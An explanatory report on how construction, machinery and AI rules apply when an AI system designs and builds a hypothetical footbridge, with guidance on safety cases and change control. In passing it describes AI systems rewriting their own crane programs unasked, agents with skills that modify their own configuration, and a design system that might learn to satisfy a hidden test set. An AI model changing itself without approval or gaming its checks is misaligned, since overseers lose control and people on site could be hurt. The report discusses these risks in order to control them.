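EN 1990 and ASCE 7 sort structures by how serious a failure would be, using consequence classes in Europe and Risk Categories I to IV in the United States. The class affects the target reliability and, in Europe, the amount of checking. An advisory annex to the 2002 edition of EN 1990 recommends an outside check only for the high-consequence class. In the medium class, where the footbridge would probably fall, the designer's colleagues may check the design. If a design-and-build system produced it, those colleagues might rely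 on that same system, so the town should pay for an outside check anyway.

Calculations, drawings and sometimes tests have to show that a design meets the same limits whether a person or an open-ended search produced it. But EN 1990 lists assumptions behind its rules, including that qualified and experienced people choose the structural system and design the structure, and that skilled people build it under adequate supervision. A layout that no qualified person chose falls outside these assumptions even if every structural member meets the limits. Having an engineer in responsible charge from the start would fix this.

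EN 1990 and ASCE 7 both allow designs that depart from their standard rules. Under EN 1990, a designer can use other rules after showing that those rules respect its principles and give at least equivalent safety, serviceability and durability. EN 1990 also allows designs based on tests. Under ASCE 7's performance-based route, the designer must show through analysis, and tests where necessary, that the design's reliability is comparable to the code's, and submit the results to the building authority and independent reviewers. An open-ended search could therefore produce a new kind of bridge that is legal to build, but the owner would have to pay for new evidence for each such design.

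All these rules treat a design as fixed once somebody has approved it and require a new check if it is revised. They don't restrict changes to the design program between projects, because nobody assessed the program itself.

European standards for fabricating steelwork limit how far a welding robot can change its own settings without new tests. The fabricator first makes and tests sample welds, and the results qualify a range of settings and steel thicknesses. The robot can adjust itself within that range. If it finds a faster setting outside the range, the fabricator has to test new samples before using that setting on a bridge.

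### The machines

ISO 17757 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous machines for earth-moving and mining. It applies to the whole system, including positioning, obstacle detection, communications and the software that supervises several machines. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots such as the one that welds the footbridge. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers its application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding fence.

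Under both standards, the evidence is mainly a risk assessment backed by tests, and it applies to a particular arrangement. A driverless excavator needs a new assessment when it moves to another site, as does a robot when it gets a different tool. Neither standard covers the cranes. Europe has separate standards for mobile cranes (EN 13000) and piling rigs (EN 16228), written mainly for machines with operators.

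In Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, ties these standards together. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), still gives the older date of 14 January. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, machines that reach the European market before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive instead. The town should therefore ask when the supplier placed each machine on the market, because a crane sold in December 2026 may not have had to meet the new rules on learning.

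Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. For six categories, however, a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the task, has to take part. The European Parliament lists two categories that concern learning:

- safety components that perform safety functions by machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour";
- machines with such systems built in, if nobody has sold the systems separately. The outside assessment then covers only those systems.

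A notified body must do the assessment here, even if the manufacturer follows every relevant standard. The draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, contrast this with a less strict list of machines, whose manufacturers may do the assessment themselves if they fully apply standards that cover all the requirements.

The use of machine learning requires a notified body only when the learning system performs a safety function, which the European Union defines as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the piling machine performs a safety function, but a program that learns the quickest order in which to drive piles does not.

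### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term clearly covers systems that keep learning in use but not fixed, hand-written programs. People disagree about whether it covers models that developers train in advance and then freeze, which include most models that suppliers sell.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that frozen models count because their behaviour came from an adaptive process and is hard to predict on new inputs, even though they are no longer learning. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain work from this reading.

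Each side can find support in the legal text. The European Union's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, exclude "software incapable of learning or evolving" that is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model cannot learn in use. Under another recital, manufacturers should consider risks from intended changes in the machine's behaviour during its life, which also suggests change after sale.

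However, the exclusion also requires that the system be "programmed" to carry out set functions, and it is doubtful that training a neural network counts as programming it. The recital that explains the need for outside assessment mentions data dependence, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, all of which a frozen model can have.

The European Commission's official guide to the Machinery Regulation was still incomplete on 11 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The Commission had released four chapters, on matters such as cybersecurity and vibration, but the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions and was still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines. Even the final guide will not be legally binding, so a court may have to decide how the regulation applies.

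Excluding frozen models fits the wording better, since a frozen model does not evolve by itself. But a manufacturer who wrongly relies on this reading will have sold a machine without a compulsory assessment, so using a notified body for any learned safety function would be prudent. A manufacturer can also avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the safety functions, for example by letting an AI system plan the crane's movements while a simple, conventionally programmed monitor enforces the limits. This is harder for functions such as recognising people in camera images, which work much better with learning.

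### What the Machinery Regulation allows to change

The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the software updates it foresees. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, explains in *The new machinery regulation is published* that the assessment must also cover how self-evolving machines behave after sale, particularly the space they move in and the tasks they perform. CEMA adds that these machines must store data each time their safety-function software makes a decision. Investigators could use these records after an accident if the learning system cannot edit them.

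A later change requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". The European Union sets three conditions for this:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk;
- the machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety controls, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

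This suits a supplier who improves the system offline and plans each release, but it works poorly for open-ended learning because a manufacturer cannot plan for changes nobody can predict. If the system changes in a dangerous way during a lift, the law could require a new assessment before the crane continues.

The definition also has gaps. If the crane's software learns to wait less time for the wind to drop, the risk increases. But the change arguably isn't substantial, because the remedy is to restore the old waiting time, not to add a guard or strengthen the crane. The law also requires the person who carries out the modification to do the reassessment. If the software modifies itself, it is unclear whether that person is the manufacturer, the contractor who left learning switched on, or nobody.

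The requirements for stopping are clearer, and they address problems that have occurred with driverless trucks. Losing or regaining a communications link must not make a machine start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding. Where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to stop all related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous, which would cover both cranes at the footbridge. But European Union law lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The site rule that a person must first check the area is stricter than that, so the owner has to put it in the contract.

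### The software

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a function that operates continuously or often, each level limits the average rate of dangerous failures per hour. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit takes a number of failure-free hours equal to about 3 divided by the limit, the same rule as for testing structures.

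| Level | Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

To show by testing that it meets SIL 2, one crane would have to run day and night for about 342 years. Engineers therefore calculate hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. Software does not wear out, so for each higher level the standard requires stricter methods of specifying, writing and testing it, and assessors with greater independence, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

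The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. It rates both AI fault correction and systems that reconfigure themselves while running as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, though a supplier can still use either after justifying it to the assessor. Machine learning is a more general problem because assessors expect to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and they cannot point to the part of a neural network that recognises a person in the rain.

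IEC 61508 allows changes to a safety function if someone first analyses their effects and then repeats the affected stages of development. A developer can do this before each release, but a function that rewrites itself during a shift can comply only if it pauses for the analysis each time.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to fill the gap on AI. It offers guidance and contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. It sorts AI by how closely it is involved in safety, from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that cannot affect safety because engineers have separated it. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

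- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and ways to check them.
- Class III technology has no known way of doing either.

The footbridge's crane planner would raise little concern under this scheme if a verified monitor separated it from the safety functions. A monitor that rewrote itself on site would probably belong to Class III. The three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn the guidance into requirements, with advice and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, so an owner should check which parts have been published before naming one in a contract.

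### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product or in the running of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a method for classifying systems in products but no complete list, because the products vary too much.

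For critical infrastructure, the Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This wording excludes most design and construction. Under this heading, an AI system that protects a waterworks from excessive pressure could be high-risk, but one that designed the pipes would not be. At the footbridge, the system most likely to be high-risk is one that controls the traffic signals during the night closure.

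The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the meaning of "safety component" in the AI Act. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Automation and performance optimisation do not count as safety functions, but a component with any purpose qualifies if its failure endangers people or property. A crane's control program might therefore qualify even though its purpose is to move loads. A program that only designs a bridge is harder to include, because it is not a component of the crane and the finished bridge is not one of the products the Act lists.

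The oversight rule is Article 14. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks and its autonomy. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
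- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

This is a reasonable list for a bridge lift, but it does not require a person to approve each action in advance. A person must be able to intervene, but the Act does not require that person to be an engineer. The organisation using the system must assign this role to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An owner who wants a hold point before the lift has to write it into the contract.

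The Digital Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, such as towns, suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. According to the European Union, the exemption for existing systems also covers later units of the same model if the design is unchanged. This gives suppliers a reason to leave a design unchanged, which helps assessors but may also discourage suppliers from correcting a known weakness if the correction would trigger the new duties.

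The Omnibus removed AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. It expects that manufacturers will avoid two separate assessments of the same component. The digital rights group EDRi criticises the move in *AI Omnibus deal* as part of a rollback of safeguards.

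Some of this criticism is fair, since the new requirements are not yet available. From January 2027 until they apply, machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on safety functions that learn, but not the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as data and oversight. A single assessment by people who understand cranes could still protect workers better than two overlapping ones. In the meantime, the European Union lets member states permit real-world trials of such systems under a national framework, and a supplier could run such a trial before offering a machine to a town.

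### The organisation, in Britain and the United States

Some rules apply to the organisation that does the work. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and auditors can certify the company against it. The certificate is evidence that the company has procedures for assessing risk and controlling changes, but it does not show that a particular version of a design program produces sound bridges. It also remains valid after a software update, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

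British law places much of the responsibility for construction safety on organisations. The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 give duties to the client, the designers and the contractors. A designer is anyone who prepares or modifies a design in the course of a business, or arranges for someone under their control to do so. Designers need suitable skills, knowledge and experience, and must reduce foreseeable risks to the people who will build, maintain or work in the structure. A company that sells finished designs from an AI system would probably be a designer. If the company sells only the software, the firm that uses it probably has the designer's duties.

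Britain also requires a competent person to plan every lifting operation. An AI system could propose the lifting plan for the footbridge, but a competent person would still have to take responsibility for it. Britain's machinery regulations date from 2008 and follow the older European directive, which has no category for self-evolving safety functions.

In the United States, no general federal law requires an outside body to approve a construction machine's AI before sale. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and OSHA can penalise those that do not. The country has adopted ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, as a national standard, but following it is generally voluntary. States license engineers, and highway agencies approve bridges.

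Some detailed American rules are stricter about autonomy, largely by accident, because they were written for human operators. OSHA's construction rules require employers to ensure that crane operators are trained, certified and evaluated. With few exceptions, an operator may not leave the controls while a load is hanging, and an operator with a safety concern must have the authority to stop and refuse the load. A crane run by an AI system alone does not fit these rules. An employer could keep a certified operator at the controls, or apply for a variance by showing that its method is at least as safe.

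A supplier may therefore find the United States easier than Europe for a driverless excavator but harder for a driverless crane. The European approach is better at finding a bad safety function before anyone gets hurt. The American approach lets companies introduce useful machines sooner, but relies more on penalties and lawsuits after something goes wrong.

### The rules applied to the footbridge

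Suppose the town is in the European Union and starts work in 2028, with machines bought after January 2027.

| Part of the project | Main rules | Main evidence | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span and supports | Eurocodes | Calculations and an independent check | Check the revised design |
| Welding robot | Machinery Regulation, ISO 10218, steelwork standards | Risk assessment of the robot cell, sample welds | New samples outside the tested range |
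| Piling machine and cranes | Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer's risk assessment | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| Crane monitor with fixed software | Machinery Regulation, IEC 61508 | Development records and tests | Analyse the effects before changing it |
| Crane monitor that learns | Machinery Regulation | Notified body's assessment | Only changes that the assessment covered |
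| AI-controlled traffic signals | AI Act | Risk management, records and human oversight | New assessment if the change is substantial |
| Lifting plan and supervision | National workplace law | A competent person's plan | Revise the plan before the lift |
| Design program | No approval rule | The engineer's review of each design | No legal check of the new version |

The Machinery Regulation would probably cover the powered damper that might cure the bounce, because it covers machines that work only once they are installed in a structure. If the damper keeps retuning itself and people's safety depends on it, the manufacturer would need a notified body to assess it. If it only makes the bridge more comfortable, the manufacturer could probably assess it alone, although a badly timed damper can make the deck dangerous. Who checks the damper could therefore depend on the purpose the manufacturer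 declares.

### The design program and the complete chain

The largest gap in the table is the design program. It has no moving parts, so it is not a machine. It is also not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, because it designs bridges rather than protecting people from a machine. A supplier could replace the program's model the night before the town's project without needing anyone's approval.

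The lack of legal approval for an AI design system arguably does not matter when a qualified engineer directs the design and an independent firm recalculates it. Structural engineers have used calculation programs for decades without any law approving them, and a bridge has to meet the Eurocodes whichever program designed it. Approving each version would also delay corrections. This argument is much weaker if the same system also checks the design and directs the machines, because one mistake can then pass through every stage.

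The EU Machinery Regulation covers part of such a chain. It treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, and it requires manufacturers to assess how the parts affect one another. This could cover a piling machine, a welding robot and two cranes under common control. But the assessment concerns hazards from the machines. It would not detect a design error, such as the system calculating the bridge as if its ends were clamped and then building it exactly as drawn.

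Structural rules and IEC 61508 both rely on independent people to catch mistakes, but neither defines independence for AI. Two agents built on the same model could design and check a bridge under different names and miss the same mistakes. An owner should not count them as independent, even if the supplier runs them in separate departments.

Liability law covers the design program more directly. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also includes digital files that allow machines to make an object, which could include the welding robot's instructions. Injured people can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence, and a court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. This gives suppliers a reason to be careful, but the directive does not require anyone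 to examine the program before the bridge opens.

Until a law covers the whole chain, the owner has to use the contract to cover what the law leaves out. IEC 61508 offers a useful model because it covers tools as well as the software they help produce. If a fault in a tool could introduce or hide an error in safety software, the developer has to assess how far to rely on that tool. A town could apply the same test to the program that designs its bridge. It could also require the supplier to name the program's version, report its known faults and accept a checker who uses neither the program nor the model behind it.

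## Putting the safety case together and handling changes

A contract can require all this evidence, but somebody still has to show that it justifies letting the system build. A safety case does this by connecting each piece of evidence to a claim about the project. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for British nuclear inspectors, defines a claim as a statement that can be shown to be true or false. Evidence is the facts behind the claim, and an argument explains why they support it.

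Suppose the claim is that the illustrative footbridge has a natural frequency of at least 5 hertz. The evidence is that the physics engine and the independent checker both calculated about 5.2 hertz. The argument is that the checker built its own model from the drawings, and the matching figures would prove little if it hadn't.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) endorses advice from two University of York researchers that a safety case should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. For the footbridge, the main claim would then be that the risks of using the system are within the limits the council has accepted.

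### The case for a frozen system

The approved design consists of the 40-tonne truss, its lifting plan and the limits on each machine, so the four claims below cover the work on site as well as the finished bridge.

| Claim | Argument | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements are right | People who know the site, the users and the codes looked for gaps in the brief | Council's decisions on purpose and risk, engineer's list of loads and limits, ground tests, comments from the lift crew and maintenance staff | A requirement nobody thought of, or weak soil between boreholes |
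| 2. The design meets them | Separate calculations agree, including for loads the optimiser never used | Worst margin, held-out checks, independent check of every joint and lifting stage, tests of sample joints | An error that both calculations share |
| 3. The built bridge matches the design | Instruments outside the system's control measured the parts that matter | Pile resistance, weld tests, survey, load test | Defects in welds that nobody tested |
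| 4. Nothing assessed has since changed | The software, machines and drawings in use are the ones that people assessed | Software fingerprints, sealed copies, machine records, register of drawings | A change to something nobody recorded |

For claim 1, people have to compare the system's interpretation of the brief with the brief itself. The tests by Jiang and colleagues leave this step out. Even when their system worked from a sketch or photograph, the physics engine checked its design against the building's true dimensions. A town would have no such set of correct dimensions to check against.

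The weakest part of claim 2 is the frequency. Under a full crowd the truss sags by about 18 millimetres, far below the limit of 160, but the frequency margin is only (5.2 − 5) / 5, or +0.04. If the truss were 8 percent less stiff than calculated, that margin would be gone. The summary of the safety case should include this weakness, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a case to identify its weaknesses clearly and explain how people will deal with them. Here, the load test addresses it by measuring the stiffness directly.

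The fingerprints in claim 4 are short codes that a standard program calculates from each file. Changing one character of a file changes its code, so an engineer can confirm in minutes that the system on site is the one that assessors examined. The files must include the system's memory and tools, and the system must not be able to control the program that calculates the codes. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the town cannot make this check and should ask for a copy that runs on equipment the town controls.

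The engineer needs the evidence for claims 1 and 2 before fabrication begins, while the evidence for claim 3 arrives stage by stage. At each hold point, the person releasing the work should see the current case, including what is missing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a common failure in which writers make an unsupported assumption in one part of a case and treat it as fact in later parts. For the footbridge, they might assume early on that the road closure will keep everybody out, then rely on that in the lifting plan although nobody has arranged for guards.

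The town would do better to list its doubts about the case in words, and decide which are worth paying to reduce, than to calculate a probability for the whole case. If each of the four claims had a 95 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. But the 95 percent would be a guess, and the claims might not be independent, because one wrong requirement could undermine several of them. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in this way would give trustworthy results in practice.

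### What lapses when the system changes itself

Suppose the piles are in and the steel is ready. Two nights before the lift, the system retrains its model on the piling records and rewrites the program that plans the crane movements. Claim 4 is now false, but much of the evidence for the other three claims is still valid.

| Evidence | After the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software fingerprints | Lapse at once | The files are different |
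| Tests of the system, including trial lifts | Lapse at once | They measured the old version's behaviour |
| The system's own records since the change | Lapse at once | The new version may record events differently |
| Automated checks that use the same model or memory | Lapse at once | The checker has changed too |
| Council's decisions and ground tests | Survive | They did not come from the system |
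| Independent check of the drawings | Survives if the drawings are the same | The forces depend on the steel, not on the program |
| Weld tests and surveys of finished parts | Survive | They measured objects that already exist |
| Proof that the crane's monitor enforces its limits | Survives if the system cannot alter the monitor | The proof covers any command |

A change to the AI system invalidates earlier evidence about its behaviour, but not evidence about the bridge. An owner who expects changes should therefore rely as much as possible on measurements of the structure and on limits that hold whatever the system does. This is the main practical answer to the argument that nobody can approve a system that keeps changing.

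The monitor keeps the cranes within their limits on load, reach and area, but it may not detect that the new program has moved the slings to a position where the truss could buckle during the lift. So the lift has to wait until engineers have checked the new plan or somebody has reloaded the old program.

Reloading the old version is usually quicker. Its test results apply again if the fingerprints match and the machines and sensors are unchanged. Somebody must also find out how a supposedly frozen system changed. Sheth and colleagues report that users of the OpenClaw agent can install "Self-Evolve" skills, which let it modify its own configuration, prompts and memory without asking. An owner should check for such skills before work starts.

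A system that changes often can spend much of its time without a valid safety case, even if reassessment is fast. If the system changes every T days and reassessment takes D days, its current version has a valid case for at most (T − D) / T of the time. With a three-week reassessment, that share is 77 percent if the system changes every 90 days and zero if it changes every night. A supplier can avoid this gap by improving the system offline and keeping the old version in use until assessors have cleared the new one.

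### How a small change doubled a load

Changes to the structure need the same discipline. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 113 people and injuring 186. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) traced the failure to the connections between the walkways' steel beams and the rods that held them up.

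One walkway hung directly below another. In the approved drawings, each rod ran from the roof through a beam of the upper walkway to a beam of the lower one. A nut under each beam carried only that walkway's share, a design load of 90 kilonewtons. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each long rod with two shorter ones, one running from the roof to the upper beam and the other from the upper beam to the lower one. The upper beam's connection to the roof rod now had to carry both walkways, so its design load rose to 181 kilonewtons.

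The total weight and the force in each length of rod did not change, so someone who checked only the roof and the rods would have found nothing new. The load increased only where the upper beam rested on its nut.

Based on laboratory tests, the upper connections had an average strength of about 83 kilonewtons. A connection that met the building code should have withstood at least 302 kilonewtons. When the walkways fell, the most heavily loaded connection was carrying about 95 kilonewtons, including 84 from the walkways' own weight.

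The original detail did not meet the code either. It had about 60 percent of the expected strength, although the National Bureau of Standards concluded it would have held the people present that evening. Recalculating the connection for the change would therefore probably have exposed the older mistake too.

The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* dates the change to January and February 1979, so there was plenty of time to catch it. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, the project manager approved the double rods conditionally. The structural engineering manager asked for a formal change request and put off the final review, but the fabricator never submitted the request. An outside detailer saw the connection on the drawings and assumed somebody had already designed it. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect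 had all stamped those drawings as reviewed.

A design-and-build system could easily propose such a change to simplify fabrication, and the approval could fail in the same way. To reduce that risk, nobody should be able to approve a change conditionally and let work on that part continue. Whoever recalculates the change should also follow the load through every connection on both sides of the changed part, until the forces match those in the approved calculation.

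### A procedure for four kinds of change

The procedure starts when a person or an automatic fingerprint comparison finds a difference from the approved version. Work that depends on the changed item stops in its safe state. An engineer then describes the change in writing and assigns it to one or more of the rows below. The contract should name the people in each role before work starts.

| Change to | Who is told | What they retest | Who approves | How to go back |
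|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure | Engineer in responsible charge, independent checker, site supervisor | Every connection and construction stage that the changed load passes through | Engineer in responsible charge, after the independent check | Reissue the last approved drawings, then remove or strengthen anything already built |
| The design system | Owner, engineer in responsible charge | Standard problems, the approved bridge, and briefs with known gaps | Owner, on the engineer's advice | Reload the sealed copy, including memory and tools |
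| The checker | Owner, independent checker, and everyone using a design that it passed | Textbook structures, designs that should fail, and a comparison with a second solver | An engineer who does not work for the system's supplier | Restore the old checker and rerun every design that the new one accepted |
| The construction machines | Site and lift supervisors, manufacturer | Stops, limits, sensors, and a full-weight trial away from the road | Lift supervisor for the cranes, site supervisor for other machines | Reach the safe state, reload the old software or replace the machine, then repeat the trial |

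Each approver also needs confirmation that any legal reassessment is complete. If a change belongs in several rows, every approver has to agree, and the retest must include all the changed parts working together. Sheth and colleagues point out that components that behave well alone can still produce harmful results in combination.

A change to the checker needs the most caution because it can affect every design without being visible in any of them. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their physics engine with a language-model judge, more than half of the designs the judge accepted violated the code. The engineer should therefore keep a private set of designs that should fail. If a new checker wrongly accepts one bad design in ten, testing it on 29 independent bad designs gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The system must never have access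 to this set, or it may learn to satisfy the test.

Changes to steel and concrete are much harder to reverse than changes to software. Restoring the old version of a design program does not correct drawings that the new version has already issued, and piles are hard to remove once installed. The engineer should therefore write down how a change would be reversed before approving it. If there is no way to reverse it, the change needs the same checks as the original design.

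The Office for Nuclear Regulation lists failing to consider the combined effect of modifications as a common fault in safety cases, so the engineer should keep a running total of the margin lost.

Some changes are urgent, such as correcting a fault that keeps a crane running after someone presses its stop button. The supervisor should take the crane out of use immediately, which needs no approval, and then put the correction through the usual change procedure. This can delay the project by days. A shorter procedure for urgent changes would be worthwhile only for a machine that is more dangerous switched off than running.

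None of this helps if people ignore the procedure. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* lists missing or unfollowed change procedures as a weakness in safety management. Blocking unapproved changes is more reliable than reminding people to follow the procedure. If the crane accepts only software with an approved fingerprint, nobody can skip the procedure by forgetting it.

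### Paper safety and confirmation bias

A safety case can give people false confidence. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), examined the aircraft's safety case as well as its design and maintenance.

Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, says the military had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturer. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at their home base had not helped write it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. About 40 percent of the risks remained open or without proper precautions, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where the fire started.

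Haddon-Cave concluded that such cases had created a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The cases were long and obscure, they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process but not the substance. The footbridge case could fail in the same way, with every fingerprint matching and every form signed but vibration still missing from the brief.

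According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the inquiry found that the aircraft would not have been lost if people had prepared the safety case with proper skill, care and attention. Preparing a safety case can evidently reveal a fatal flaw if the people doing it look for one.

A safety case starts from the desired conclusion, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. This bias makes the people writing the case less likely to look for evidence against it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find the criticism about confirmation bias credible but reject others, such as the claim that people write safety cases only at the end of a project.

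There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson argues that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a well-known critic of safety cases, gives too much weight to the Nimrod case and too little to researchers who have found benefits. But he agrees that rigorous evidence is lacking, since major accidents are rare and have many causes. Habli and colleagues add that one could ask of any safety activity whether it works and is worth its cost. An owner should therefore treat a safety case as a way of organising evidence, not as evidence itself.

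Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role in them. British military aviation still uses safety cases. Its regulator, the MAA, has a manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, which includes a worked argument and a chapter on pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

A small town with no bridge engineers will find it difficult to write the safety case in-house. The engineer in responsible charge could own it instead, with the supplier providing evidence and the lift crew and maintenance staff commenting on drafts. The main document should be short enough for the lift supervisor to read before a shift.

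A stronger remedy for confirmation bias is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. For each claim, this critic would say in advance what result would show it to be false, then look for that result. For claim 3, the result might be a sag of more than 9.6 millimetres in the load test. The critic's fee must not depend on the outcome. Hiring a critic costs more, and one who has to find faults may delay the project over trivial points, so the engineer should be able to reject an objection by giving a written reason.

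The design-and-build system should not write its own safety case. A language model can produce hundreds of fluent pages in minutes, so a long safety case no longer shows that somebody spent time on the problem. A separate AI system could help by searching the case for contradictions and missing evidence, but finding none would be only weak evidence that none exist.

### When to permit the work

The table below combines four properties of a project. "Reversible" means that people can find and correct a mistake before anyone gets hurt. A "frozen" system may still adjust settings if engineers have already calculated the worst effects of those adjustments. "Permit" applies only if the project has an adequate safety case, has an engineer in responsible charge and complies with the law.

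| Consequence of failure | Reversible | Design | System during the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: damage only, nobody within reach | Either | Either | Frozen | Permit |
| Low | Either | Either | Changes itself | Permit with conditions: fenced site, physical limits, independent records |
| Medium: could kill a few people | Yes | Familiar | Frozen | Permit |
| Medium | No | Familiar | Frozen | Permit with conditions: outside check, and a hold point before each irreversible step |
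| Medium | Either | New | Frozen | Permit with conditions: as above, plus tests of load-bearing parts and an analysis based on a different theory |
| High: could kill many people | Either | Familiar | Frozen | Permit with conditions: outside check of the whole design, and a hold point at every stage |
| High | Either | New | Frozen | Refuse until smaller structures of the same kind have supplied evidence |
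| Medium or high | Either | Either | Changes itself | Refuse |
| Any | Either | Either | Can change its own checker, limits or safety records | Refuse |

The footbridge is a familiar truss whose failure could kill a few people, and a mistake during the lift may be impossible to correct. The town should permit the bridge with conditions if the system is frozen. If the system rewrites its crane program two nights before the lift, the town should refuse until somebody restores the old version or engineers clear and freeze the new one. The town could more freely permit the robot to weld members in a closed workshop, because inspectors can reject a bad weld before anyone depends on it.

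The boundaries between the rows are matters of judgement, and following the table will rule out some projects that would have gone well. The table also does not account for the harm of waiting. In a rescue from a damaged building, for example, the official in charge may reasonably accept a system that adapts as it works, as long as it cannot change its own limits.

### Monitoring the bridge in use

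Once the bridge is open, claim 4 has to cover its physical condition as well as the software and drawings. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to state how long it is valid and what inspection and maintenance it depends on. Operators of British nuclear sites must also review their safety cases periodically. A footbridge needs far less paperwork, but its safety case should include an expiry date, a list of inspections and the name of the person responsible for acting on the results.

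The natural frequency is useful to measure because it falls when the bridge loses stiffness or gains mass. The illustrative truss starts at 5.2 hertz and must stay at or above 5. Since frequency varies with the square root of stiffness divided by mass, a 7.5 percent loss of stiffness alone would lower it to the limit. The engineer could investigate if the frequency falls to 5.1 hertz, and close the bridge if it falls below 5 until somebody has found the cause.

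Ordinary maintenance could have the same effect. Suppose a crew covers the 120 square metres of deck with 12 millimetres of asphalt. This adds about 3.4 tonnes, and if it adds no stiffness the frequency becomes

5.2 × √(40 / 43.4) ≈ 4.99 hertz.

The crew would probably see this as resurfacing, but it changes the structure, so it belongs in the first row of the change procedure.

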